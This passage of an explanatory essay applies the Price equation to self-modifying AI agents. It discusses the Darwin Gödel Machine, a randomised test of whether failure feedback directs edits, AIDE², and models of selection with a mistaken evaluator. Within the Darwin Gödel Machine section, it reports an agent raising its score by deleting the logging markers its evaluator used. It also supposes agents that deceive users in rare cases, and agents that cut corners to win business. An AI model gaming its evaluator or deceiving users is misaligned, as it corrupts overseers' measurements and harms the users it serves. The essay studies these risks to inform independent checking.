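For a cleaner comparison, suppose every agent starts by spending 0.4 on copying and half of them have the habit. Each agent again leaves five successors per unit spent, so all agents in the first generation leave two successors and there is no selection. In the second generation, agents with the habit spend only 0.3 and leave an average of 1.5 successors, while the rest still leave 2. The share of agents without the habit therefore rises from 50% in the second generation to 57% in the third, 73% in the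 fourth and 91% in the fifth. By the fifth generation, agents with the habit spend nothing on copying and leave no successors.

In this example, the habit reduces the number of successors left by an agent's descendants, but not by the agent itself. The selection term for the agent's own generation is therefore zero, and a developer who checked it only once might conclude that the habit was safe. Detecting selection on a way of choosing requires following its holders' descendants for several generations.

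An agent could keep the habit and avoid the loss if something stopped the other lineages from gaining on it. The example has no such safeguard, and it assumes that the agents never notice their kind is disappearing. An agent with foresight might stop reducing its successors' share once it reached 0.3. Its lineage would still shrink as a proportion of the population, but more slowly, because the others leave two successors for every 1.5 of its own.

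### Why the direction of change is not enough

A population may move towards a goal its members share without selection causing the move. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Each learner took five singers from the previous generation as models. The trait was how unpredictable a song was. Predictable songs are easier to remember and sing.

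In the first version, learners preferred singers with simple songs and on average reproduced what they heard. In the second, they chose whom to copy at random but simplified the songs a little because they remembered them imperfectly. In the third, they preferred singers with elaborate songs but forgot so much that the next generation's songs were still simpler. Songs became simpler in almost the same way in all three versions, even though selection favoured simplicity in the first, played no part in the second and favoured complexity in the third.

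The same difficulty arises with agents. If a population of agents becomes more cautious over a year, the agents may be designing more cautious successors, or customers may be renting more copies of the cautious ones. Customers may even prefer reckless agents, with redesign more than offsetting that preference. Telling these explanations apart requires a record of which agent produced which, how many successors each left, and how the successors differed from the agent that produced them.

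Experimenters can sometimes measure the selection and transmission terms separately. Nettle describes a study by Eriksson and Coultas in which people chose which of several stories to read and then retold a story they had received. They favoured disgusting content both in their choice of story, which measures selection, and in the changes they made in retelling, which measure transmission.

Copying errors also make successors differ from their parents, so a transmission term alone is not evidence of choice. If most errors do damage, the average difference will be negative even though nobody intended it. Deliberate choice can also work through the selection term. When a developer reviews a hundred agents and deletes fifty, the choice changes how many successors the agents leave, not what those successors are like. The equation separates unequal copying from change between parent and successor,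 which is close to, but not the same as, the distinction between selection and choice.

### Description and cause

The Price equation is an identity, so it holds for any figures and no observation could contradict it. It also does not predict the next generation. The later generations in the examples came from an added assumption that each unit of resources yields five successors.

Some critics think this makes the equation empty. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to footballers saying they will win by scoring more goals than the other team. He answers that a child learning the game needs this information, and that the equation is useful because it defines selection, not because it predicts anything. This is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether selection caused a particular change.

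For that purpose, the selection term has a weakness that Okasha and Otsuka describe in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*. A trait can be correlated with success without causing it. For example, the heavy copiers might also rent cheaper machines, and would have left three successors however they divided their resources. Luck can also produce a correlation, as the workshop report *Natural Selection beyond Life?* notes. If there are only two agents and a power cut destroys one, the covariance will probably not be zero, whatever trait we measure. Gardner corrects for luck by using the number of successors an agent could expect to leave, but somebody then has to estimate that number.

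Okasha and Otsuka also found a less obvious problem, that the contributions of selection and transmission may not sum to the total change. They measure each contribution by asking what would have happened without it. In the case where only the light copiers redesign their successors, the average rises by 0.075. Without any redesign it would have risen by 0.1, so redesign made a difference of −0.025. Without selection, each agent would have left two successors and the average would have fallen by 0.05, so selection made a difference of 0.125. The two differences sum to 0.1, not to the actual rise of 0.075.

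The missing 0.025 comes from splitting the equation into three parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + Cov(*w*, *δ*)/w̄ + δ̄

In the example these are 0.1, 0.025 and −0.05. The middle part is the covariance between an agent's fitness and the change it makes to its successors. It is positive here because only the agents with the most successors leave the share unchanged. It is zero when all agents make the same change, and the contributions then add up. A nonzero middle part therefore shows that different ways of choosing go with different numbers of successors. This is a useful sign that selection may be acting on the habit of choosing, although it can't reveal a habit that lowers fitness only in later generations.

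The middle part can be counted with either selection or transmission. The standard equation counts it with transmission, which gives 0.1 for selection and −0.025 for transmission. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses a version that counts it with selection, which gives 0.125 and −0.05. Both versions are correct, so a figure for selection's contribution is incomplete without the version used to calculate it.

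Okasha and Otsuka's comparison assumes that the number of successors an agent leaves does not influence how it designs them. They consider this realistic in biology, but it could easily fail for software, since an agent that expects to run on ten thousand machines may design its successors differently from one that expects to run on two. The comparison also requires an assumption about agents that leave no successors. Price set *δ* to zero for them. Okasha and Otsuka would use the change such an agent would have made, which nobody can observe in a dead organism. It may be possible to observe it in a program that a developer has shut down, by restarting the program in isolation and asking it for a design.

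Philosophers still disagree about whether this is the right way to interpret the terms causally. Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, argues that Okasha and Otsuka set aside hidden common causes for simplicity, and that partial derivatives of the equation would give a better causal account than their hypothetical comparisons. *The problem with the price equation* (2020) goes further, arguing that the equation is so general that its terms lose their meaning. *The Generalized Price Equation* offers a set of similar identities, one for each model that might have produced the data, and treats each identity's terms as meaningful only if its model is the true one.

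These criticisms should lower confidence in causal claims based only on records of what a population did. They matter less where people can intervene. A developer could rerun the same population twice, once allowing agents to make only exact copies of themselves and once limiting every agent to the same number of successors. The results would show what redesign and selection each contribute under those conditions.

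### What counts as a member of the population

Anyone computing a covariance first has to decide what the members of the population are and which of them to include. Gardner calls these the unit of selection and the arena of selection. A different choice of either can move the same change from one term to the other.

Suppose an agent devotes a share of 0.4 to copying and drafts four designs for its successor, with shares of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. It tests them, builds the one with 0.2 and discards the rest. If we count agents, one parent left one successor, so there was no selection and the whole change of −0.2 is due to transmission. If we count drafts, they averaged 0.4, the same as their parent, and only one survived, so the whole change is due to selection. "The agent chose its successor" and "selection took place among the drafts" therefore describe the same event.

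Grouping raises a similar problem. The covariance for a whole population equals the covariance between the averages of its groups plus the average covariance within the groups. Suppose eight agents from the original example work in two firms, one with three light copiers and one heavy copier, the other with one light copier and three heavy ones. The calculation assigns 0.025 of the 0.1 selection term to differences between the firms and 0.075 to differences within them. If the agents are regrouped so that one firm has all four heavy copiers and the other all four light ones, the calculation assigns the whole 0.1 to differences between the firms, although no agent's fitness has changed and the firms have done nothing to affect it.

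Okasha and Otsuka make this point with deer. A herd of fast deer does better than a herd of slow deer, but only because each fast deer does better, so it would be wrong to conclude that selection had favoured the herd as a unit. In other cases the firm does matter. If an agent's restraint leaves more machines free for its colleagues, firms with many restrained agents may grow faster even though each restrained agent does worse than less restrained agents in the same firm. Deciding which case applies requires knowing how the agents affect each other, not just the covariances.

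Sometimes nobody can say who descended from whom. Nettle describes two researchers who develop a theory by sending drafts back and forth, so that each influences the other and neither is the ancestor. He considers counting songs instead of singers, since a later performance cannot influence an earlier one. But when a song draws on a very large number of earlier songs, ancestry again stops being useful. Agents that constantly exchange pieces of code present both difficulties. It may be possible to trace a single piece of code through such a population even when a whole agent cannot be traced. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* applies the Price equation to knowledge that contributors modify in turn, and compares the strength of selection under different ways of dividing the population.

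The choice of population members matters most for a single agent with no copies or rivals. If it edits itself, we can treat the new version as its only successor. Its fitness is then the average fitness, so the covariance term is zero. All of its change belongs to the transmission term, whether the agent becomes wiser or stops functioning.

In the experiments that Nettle calls transmission chains, one person hears a story and repeats it, the next person repeats that version, and so on. Each version has exactly one descendant, so selection is impossible, yet the material changes greatly within a few steps, and in consistent directions. In some chains it develops grammatical regularities like those of real languages. The people in these chains were not trying to redesign anything, so a lone agent that rewrites itself could also change greatly without selection or a plan.

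An agent may also look solitary only because the arena is too small. A company that runs one agent and replaces it once a year will find no selection in its own records. But if five other companies do the same, and customers switch to whichever agent charges least, the six agents form a population, and the covariance between trait and fitness across them may be large. We can conclude that a lone agent faces no selection only if the arena includes everything that could compete with it.

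## Testing whether an agent's changes to itself are directed

An agent's stated reason for a change is weak evidence that the change is directed, because a change made for a good reason may fix a different problem from the one intended, or none at all. Biologists once had the same difficulty telling whether changes in bacteria were directed, and a recent test of self-modifying agents is partly based on their solution.

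When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, a few cells often survive, and their descendants resist the virus too. The virus might have caused the resistance, or those cells might already have been resistant through mutations unrelated to the virus. The survivors look the same either way. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück distinguished the two explanations with the fluctuation test. They grew many small cultures separately, exposed each to the virus and counted the resistant cells in each.

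In an invented example, each culture grows from one cell to 1,024 in ten doublings. If the virus causes resistance, every cell has the same small chance of acquiring it on exposure. With an average of three resistant cells per culture, nearly all cultures would have between zero and eight, and the variance would about equal the mean. If mutations instead arise during growth, earlier ones leave more resistant cells. A mutation at the last doubling leaves one resistant cell, while a mutation when the culture has four cells leaves 256. Most cultures would then have few or no resistant cells, and an occasional culture would have hundreds.

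Luria and Delbrück found the second pattern, with a variance far larger than the mean. The mutations had arisen before exposure to the virus, so the virus selected them but did not direct them. An experimenter can test agents more directly by randomly choosing which problem each agent sees before it changes itself.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine suits such a test because it usually picks the problem at random and its records are public. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible for most real changes, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with tests on programming tasks. Their system starts with one coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The agent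 rewrites this program, including its prompts, tools and working routine, but the language model never changes.

Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. It picks a task that the parent failed. A separate reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's log, its attempted solution and the hidden tests, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal in a copy of its own code. It sees the proposal but not the failure.
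4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, and more if it does well. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Selection enters through the choice of parent. An agent with score *s* and *c* working children gets the weight

1/(1 + e^(−10(*s* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *c*)

and its chance of being the parent is its share of all the weights. In an invented archive of three agents, the choice would work like this:

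| Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of becoming the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 0.100 | 35% |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.134 | 48% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.047 | 17% |

Agents with high scores have more children, but the system also returns to agents it has rarely used and never rules one out for a low score.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents began to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts and pick the best. Some of the improvement carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, however,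 the advantage shrank to about one percentage point when Zhang and colleagues changed the model.

They also ran two reduced versions on SWE-bench. The best score was 39.0% when the first agent did all the editing, and 23.0% when there was no archive and each new working agent replaced its parent.

These scores are good evidence that the whole process works, but they don't show that an edit repairs the failure that prompted it. An edit may help regardless of which failure prompted it, or the system may make many edits of mixed quality and build on the ones that happen to work. A score can also rise without any improvement, as when one agent removed the logging markers that its evaluator relied on.

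Work on prompts also gives reason to doubt that an agent's changes to itself are directed. Some programs improve a prompt by asking a language model to criticise its results, and treat the criticism as a "textual gradient", a direction in which to change the prompt. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* that these methods often help, but that the gradient analogy does not explain why. Rong He (2026) reports in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* that the methods worked about as well in the 2025 experiments when the feedback came from deliberately wrong labels.

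### A randomised test

Rong He compares the failure shown, called the target, with the parent's other failures. Suppose a parent failed ten tasks and the system drew one of them at random as the target. If the new agent solves two of the ten, and the choice of target made no difference, the target had a two in ten chance of being one of those two. The sum of these chances over many edits is the number of targets we would expect to be repaired without directed change. If edits are directed at their targets, the actual number should be higher.

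The test works even though each agent's history affects which parents and failures come later, because every draw is random given what came before. It also allows for some edits being better than others, because it compares tasks within the same new agent.

To measure the strength of the evidence, Rong He uses a running bet that edits are directed. The stake starts at 1, and each edit multiplies it by 1 + λ(*y* − *q*), where λ is the size of the bet, *q* is the chance just described, and *y* is 1 if the new agent solved the target and 0 if it didn't. With *q* = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, the stake is multiplied by 1.4 if the new agent solved the target and by 0.9 if it didn't. If edits are undirected, the multiplier averages 1, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A stake of 20 would therefore be good evidence of direction.

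Six runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine and its reduced versions contained 145 edits that this test could use. The new agents solved 12 of their targets (8.3%), against 16.4 expected, and 11.6% of their parents' other failures. Averaged over 20 bet sizes, the stake ended at 0.15. The shortfall is small enough to be chance, so there is no reason to think that showing a failure made its repair less likely.

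The edits also did not favour other tasks in the target's programming language or software project. The test could still have missed a small effect. A more conventional version would have detected an 8-point rise in the repair rate 89% of the time and a 6-point rise 72% of the time.

An observer who ignored the failed attempts in the logs could easily have concluded the opposite. On SWE-bench, the system sometimes gives the parent a goal that its designers wrote in advance, such as to stop submitting empty solutions. Of the 25 attempts with this goal, eight produced a working agent that got through at least 50 test tasks, and all eight agents submitted fewer empty solutions than their parents. But over all attempts, the success rate was 8 in 25 with the goal and 22 in 101 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. A test of directed change therefore has to count failed attempts.

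### Improvement from edits with no average benefit

Even if edits are not aimed at particular failures, they might help on average. The run without an archive is the best test of this, because each working agent replaced its parent whether or not it scored better, so the only selection was the removal of agents that no longer worked. Over 80 attempts, the best score rose only from 0.20 to 0.233. About 26 attempts produced a working agent, so an average gain of half a percentage point per edit would have added about 13 points. Rong He concludes that the average gain was probably no more than about half a point, though it may not have been zero.

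In the full system, a typical edit repaired about seven tasks and broke about six, out of 58. The average gain was 1.1 points, but individual results varied widely, and selection can use that variation. If each edit were equally likely to add or remove 6 points, a developer who made four edited copies and kept the best would gain 6 points in 15 cases out of 16 and lose 6 in the other. The developer would gain 5.25 points a round on average, although the average edit would gain nothing.

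Rong He simulated the three SWE-bench runs on this assumption, giving the edits an average effect of zero and otherwise following the system's own rules. The spread of effects, the share of working agents and the measurement noise came from the logs.

| Run | Best score observed | Median best score in simulation | Middle 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.37–0.65 |
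| First agent does all the editing | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.31–0.59 |
| No archive | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23–0.27 |

The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulation uses figures from the runs it reproduces, and the range for the full system is so wide that it also includes the best score of the run with a fixed editor. The simulation shows that selection could have produced the rise even if the edits had no benefit on average, but other explanations remain possible. If this explanation is right, the transmission term of the Price equation was close to zero in these runs, and nearly all the improvement came from selection.

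The edits were still more directed than mutations are. About half of the full system's attempts on SWE-bench produced a working agent, which random alterations would rarely do. But the logs don't show a narrower kind of direction, in which a particular failure leads to an edit that repairs it.

The one clear advantage of self-editing was that more attempts produced a working agent. On SWE-bench, 49% did when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the first agent edited all its descendants. On Polyglot, the rates were 75% and 23%. Between the first and second halves of the SWE-bench runs, the rate rose from 43% to 55% with self-editing and fell from 42% to 23% when the first agent did the editing. Rong He found no sign that better agents made more valuable edits, so self-editing seems to help by providing more working agents for selection to act on. This evidence comes from only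 a few runs.

### Why feedback may matter without showing up

An editor can make use of a failure without repairing it more often than other failures. The Darwin Gödel Machine is set up to propose improvements that are not specific to the task, and in one run three different failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines. If such a tool helps equally with every task, the test would not show that the change was directed.

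The difference in repair rates between the target and other failures depends on how many causes the failures have. Suppose an idealised editor always finds and removes the cause of the failure it sees, and the parent's failures have *n* equally common causes. The editor always repairs the target and repairs any other failure with probability 1/*n*, so the difference is 1 − 1/*n*. With ten causes the difference is 90 percentage points, and with one cause it is zero, even though the editor has fixed every failure.

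The difference is also small if the editor cannot fix most causes of failure. Suppose that nine failures in ten come from weaknesses of the language model, which the editor cannot change, and the rest come from ten equally common faults in the code. Even with a perfect diagnosis, the editor repairs the target failure one time in ten and other failures about one time in a hundred, a difference of only 9 percentage points. This may be close to the real situation. In the main SWE-bench run, only about 17% of failures had a recognisable sign of a fault in the code around the model, though others may have had such faults without the sign.

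The null result therefore does not show that feedback is useless. It also comes from a single preprint about one system, which used o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those models are old by late 2026 standards, and a stronger model might be more reliable at working out repairs from failures.

### Experiments in which feedback directed the repair

Rong He also ran experiments in which the editor saw the failed question and its correct answer. In the first, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 180 reasoning questions using a short set of written instructions, then revised the instructions after seeing one failure. The revisions were clearly directed, as they repaired the question shown in 14 of 27 cases, against 7.6 expected.

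The revisions also lowered the model's score by 19 points on average, because a typical revision repaired about 10 answers and broke about 44. Many of the losses came from revisions that rewrote the line on the length and form of answers. An agent can therefore target a fault and repair it but still make itself worse overall.

The outcome was better when many failures had a common cause. Rong He added some bad rules to the instructions, including one to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. Revisions then raised the score by 5.4 points on average. They fixed the question shown 61% of the time and other failures 24% of the time.

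Even here the model often misunderstood what had gone wrong. Another bad rule told it to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the test required "5". In six of twelve such cases, the model explained that it had failed to follow the rule, when in fact it had followed it. None of the twelve revisions stopped the rule from doing damage, and two stated it more firmly. (Rong He's paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the author or an AI assistant classified these explanations.)

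A second study, with an analysis plan written in advance, kept the target failure the same and varied which failure the editor was shown. Qwen3-4B repaired the target 20 percentage points more often when shown that failure than when shown another from the same category (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 31.8 points). For Phi-4-mini, another small model, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant.

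The third case was an agent that answered questions about a shop's database by writing short programs. Showing the editor another failure of the same type helped the agent as much as showing it the target failure, but showing it a failure of a different type helped much less. Failures of the same type often had the same cause, so the feedback was useful even though it didn't matter which of them the editor saw.

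The study also compared longer series of edits, using questions the editor never saw. It included GEPA, an existing method that improves prompts by having a model analyze its failures. When the instructions contained the bad rounding rule, GEPA and two simpler eight-step procedures all gained 13 to 15 points by removing it. When the instructions had no planted fault, none of the three gained more than a point on average. This suggests that whether there is a fault worth repairing matters more than the method of repair, though the comparison used only one small model.

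### Stronger systems of 2026

Later systems let agents change more of the process. The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot alter its archive or its rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit the procedure that produces their modifications.

In *MetaShare*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended Hyperagents with a shared record of which past edits raised the score and which lowered it. They shuffled the records of failed edits, so that the agents read just as much text but could no longer learn from it which edits to avoid. The median score on Polyglot was 0.45 with the true records and 0.38 with the shuffled ones. This is fairly direct evidence that the content of a failure can guide later changes. But the agents could switch to a different language model during a run, and the full system reached only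 0.34 with the model held fixed, so some of the gap may come from the choice of model. The failures were also failed edits, not failed tasks, and the comparison measures the final score after selection rather than whether an edit fixed the problem it targeted.

Two studies of written instructions give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) reports that choosing more carefully which failures GEPA reflects on raised the score by 8.9% on one benchmark and by 1.4% on another, though the 1.4% gain is within the margin of error. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) compared kinds of feedback in 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Feedback on failures alone led to an improvement in 11 combinations, feedback on both failures and successes in 10, and feedback on successes alone in 6, but no kind of feedback was best in all 14.

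*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious system, AIDE². Its agents do research tasks such as training models and designing algorithms. An outer agent rewrites the code of the best research agent so far, and the system keeps the rewrite if the new agent gets a higher grade on hidden tests. In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. On four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection, the last accepted agent matched or beat an agent that people had developed over two years.

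Seven accepted rewrites are not in themselves evidence of directed change. In a series of 100 independent scores with no upward trend, the expected number of new records after the first score is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2. Two further runs of AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites, so the three runs averaged 4.3. The comparison is rough because the rewrites were not independent, but the number of accepted rewrites is clearly weak evidence of how well the editor chooses its changes. The results on the four other benchmarks are better evidence. They show that the improvement was real, because lucky grades would not have carried over, but selection among undirected rewrites could also have produced that improvement.

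The final agent's code contains both well-aimed and poorly aimed changes. One task's scoring program crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the agent gained a small patch for exactly that fault. Another change added a rule meant to stop the agent from choosing solutions that had scored well by luck. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on later runs and found that it had never altered a choice. It survived because it was part of a rewrite that scored well.

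In the main run of AIDE², the human-built outer agent stayed the same throughout, so the run does not show an agent editing itself in the strict sense. Srikanth and colleagues tested separately whether an improved agent could do the outer agent's job better. Over three runs each, the average grade was 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. They call this result inconclusive, and more runs would have been too expensive.

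Adding Rong He's test to a system of this kind would take far fewer resources. The system would have to draw the target failure at random and record, for each edit, whether the new agent solved the target, how many of the parent's other failures it solved, and how many correct answers it lost. The test would still miss edits that help only later, for example by making the agent a better editor. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which is meant to account for such edits by evaluating an agent on its whole line of descendants.

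## How fast chosen change is compared with selection

Selection and deliberate change can bring a population to the same behaviour, but one may take far longer. Lo and Zhao calculate the difference in time using a model of agent-directed evolution. They compare a population that only selection can change with populations whose members also learn or search for improvements.

### What a lineage loses by behaving unsuitably

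Suppose every copy of an agent prepares for one of two kinds of work. In each generation only one kind is available, the same one for every copy. Copies that prepared for it leave *m* successors each, and the others leave none. The first kind comes up with probability *p*, and a share *f* of the lineage prepares for it. Successors inherit this share, which Lo and Zhao call the lineage's behaviour.

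The lineage grows by a factor of *m* × *f* when the first kind of work comes up and *m* × (1 − *f*) when the second does. Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, the long-run speed depends on the average logarithm of these factors:

ln *m* + *p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

A lineage does best when *f* equals *p*, meaning that it divides its copies in the same proportions as the work. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) explains why, using the example of an environment that rewards completing a task in 80% of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20%. A copy that always pursues the task succeeds 80% of the time, while one that follows an 80–20 mixture succeeds only 68% of the time. But if every copy pursues the task, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. Brennan and colleagues note that this result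 depends on all copies facing the same conditions and on failed copies leaving no successors. Under milder conditions, the best mixture may be different.

A lineage with any other behaviour grows more slowly than it could. Lo and Zhao call the difference growth regret, and it equals

*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

In the worked case, *p* stays at 0.40 for a long time and then changes permanently to 0.60. A lineage that still behaves at 0.40 loses 0.081 a generation, so it grows about 8% less per generation than it would at 0.60. At 0.50, half as far from the best behaviour, it would lose 0.020, about a quarter as much.

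### Three ways to close the gap

When the environment changes, one agent in 10,000 already behaves at 0.60. These agents and their descendants, the adapted lineage, never change. All the other agents start at 0.40 and form the main lineage. The population's loss depends on its average behaviour, and the distance of that average from 0.60 is the main lineage's share of the population multiplied by the main lineage's distance from 0.60. The population can therefore improve because the main lineage's share shrinks or because its behaviour moves closer to 0.60.

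With selection alone, the main lineage stays at 0.40 and only its share can fall. With inherited learning, it also closes a fixed fraction of its remaining distance each generation and passes the result on. Lo and Zhao call this fraction λ and set it at one tenth.

Under agent-directed evolution, the agent first drafts one or more variants of its own behaviour. Each variant closes a random fraction of the distance, from zero to a fixed maximum, which is half in the worked case. An external evaluator picks the variant closest to 0.60, and the agent then learns from there as before. All three versions end each generation with the same selection step, in which the lineages reproduce according to how well their behaviour fits the work that came up.

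Lo and Zhao prove how fast the loss shrinks in the long run under each mechanism. In the table, Δ is the main lineage's initial loss of 0.081, and *G* is the average of −ln(1 − *f*), where *f* is the fraction of the distance that the chosen variant closes.

| Mechanism | Long-run rate | Rate in the worked case | Fall in the loss per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 2Δ | 0.162 | 15% |
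| Inherited learning | −2 ln(1 − λ) | 0.211 | 19% |
| Search and learning, one variant | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2*G* | 0.824 | 56% |

The factor of 2 appears because the loss varies roughly with the square of the distance.

In the long run, learning is faster than selection when λ, the fraction of the distance that learning closes per generation, is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ). Once the adapted lineage has become common, selection removes a fraction 1 − e^(−Δ) of the main lineage's remaining share in a typical generation. In the worked case, this threshold is 7.8%. It rises with Δ because selection works faster against a poorly adapted lineage.

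### 145 generations or 22

Lo and Zhao simulated the worked case 200,000 times and counted the generations until only a given part of the initial loss remained.

| Loss remaining | Selection alone | Inherited learning | Search, one variant | Search, ten variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 130 | 15 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

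The figure of 145 generations is easy to check by hand. When the first kind of work comes up, the adapted lineage grows by a factor of 0.6*m* and the main lineage by a factor of 0.4*m*, so the ratio of adapted to main agents rises by a factor of 1.5. When the second kind comes up, the ratio falls by the same factor. In ten generations, the ratio rises six times and falls four times on average, a net gain of two steps. To cut the loss to 1%, the ratio must go from 1:9,999 to about 9:1, which takes 29 net steps, or 145 generations.

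Most of this time passes while the adapted lineage is still too rare to affect the average. If a tenth of the population had behaved at 0.60 from the start, the same calculation would give 60 generations. The difference between 145 and 22 generations therefore comes more from the rarity of the adapted lineage than from the speed of learning. The long-run rates, 0.162 and 0.211, are fairly close.

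Learning doesn't have this delay. The main lineage's distance shrinks by a tenth in each generation, so about a tenth of the original distance is left after 22 generations, however rare the adapted lineage is.

Each additional variant speeds up adaptation, but by less than the one before. If no variant can close more than half the distance, reaching the 1% mark takes at least three generations, however many variants the agent drafts. Lo and Zhao also let the agent decide how many to draft. If each variant uses a twentieth of the resources that a generation's learning does, drafting five uses the fewest resources overall in the worked case. The best number falls to three if a variant can close at most a fifth of the distance, and to zero if it can close at most half a percent. An agent that ignores the resources used would draft as many as it can. Lo and Zhao compare this to OpenAI's use of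 roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

### Why selection fades without stopping

Selection depends on differences in growth, and learning removes them. At the start, the adapted lineage gains on the main lineage at 0.081 a generation. After ten generations of learning, the main lineage has reached 0.53, and the advantage has fallen to about 0.010. The advantages over all generations sum to about 0.42, which raises the ratio of adapted to main agents by a factor of only about 1.5. The adapted lineage thus typically grows from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5 in 10,000 and stays there. Almost every agent in the improved population descends from agents that began with the wrong behaviour.

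This is the clearest formal support for the claim that an agent can escape selection, in the sense that it can improve without being replaced. The selection step runs in every generation, yet nearly all the improvement comes from learning. In biology, *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* similarly treats natural selection and the inheritance of parents' adaptive responses as two independent causes of adaptation.

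Slow learning can be worse for the population than none. When λ is 0.01, the loss takes 223 generations to fall to 1%, compared with 145 under selection alone. The main lineage learns slowly, but just fast enough to avoid being replaced by agents that already behave well. Similarly, a developer who patches a poor system a little in each version may keep it in use longer than if it had never improved.

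### When the evaluator has the wrong target

So far the evaluator has known which behaviour suits the environment, but Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with a mistaken target. The agent's variants and learning then move towards that target, and the evaluator picks the variant closest to it. Selection still depends on how many successors each lineage leaves.

Their theorem has three parts. By the evaluator's measure, the main lineage improves exactly as fast as it would with a correct target, and more variants speed up this improvement. But its true loss settles above zero, and more search only makes it settle there sooner. The adapted lineage still has the best behaviour and slowly outgrows the main one, so the population as a whole eventually recovers.

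If the target in the worked case is 0.55, the main lineage approaches it at the search rate of 0.82 and keeps a true loss of 0.0051 a generation. Selection corrects the population at twice that rate in the long run, about 0.010. Since the adapted lineage gains only 0.0051 a generation, it needs about 1,800 generations to grow from 1 in 10,000 to half the population. This takes 600 years if a generation is a new release every four months, or 75 days if it is a round of copying that takes an hour.

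The next table applies the same formulas to other targets, treating the main lineage as if it had reached its target from the start.

| Evaluator's target | Loss that remains, per generation | Compared with the initial loss | Generations until the adapted lineage is half the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.0051 | 6% | about 1,800 |
| 0.50 | 0.0201 | 25% | about 460 |
| 0.30 | 0.1920 | 237% | about 50 |

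Selection removes large errors fairly quickly but leaves small ones for a very long time. If the target is 0.30, the agent makes itself less suited to its environment while its evaluator shows steady progress. If the target is 0.55, the agent removes 94% of its loss within a few generations, and a developer who looked only at growth would be satisfied with the result.

An error that barely slows growth may still matter a great deal to people. An agent might deceive its users in rare cases that hardly affect sales, so selection would do almost nothing to correct this. Lo and Zhao conclude that people should check improvements independently of the system's own evaluator, and may need to limit or suspend self-improvement when checking can't keep up. The first recommendation follows from the theorem, since more search never corrects the target. The second depends on how much harm a wrong target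 does, which the model doesn't measure.

"Right" in this theorem means only "fastest-growing". A companion paper by Lo and Zhao (2026), *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, shows that this can be far from what people want. In its model, an AI system that serves humans gives up resources it could have used to copy itself, while its rivals share the benefits of a thriving human population. Selection favours some service if people preferentially restore helpful AI systems after a shared failure. This advantage can disappear when AI systems no longer need people to restore them.

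So selection may also move an agent away from a good standard. Suppose a developer deliberately sets the target at 0.55 because agents that behave at 0.60 win business by cutting corners. The careful lineage still loses ground at 0.0051 a generation. Slow selection was a defect when the evaluator was mistaken, but here it gives the developer time to change what the market rewards.

### How far the result depends on the assumptions

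The model assumes that learning and search always move towards the target, and this assumption accounts for more of the speedup than choosing among variants does. When the agent drafts only one variant, the evaluator has nothing to choose between, but the time still falls from 22 generations to 6.2 because the agent gets a second change per generation that can't go in the wrong direction. Choosing among ten variants then reduces the time to 3.9 generations.

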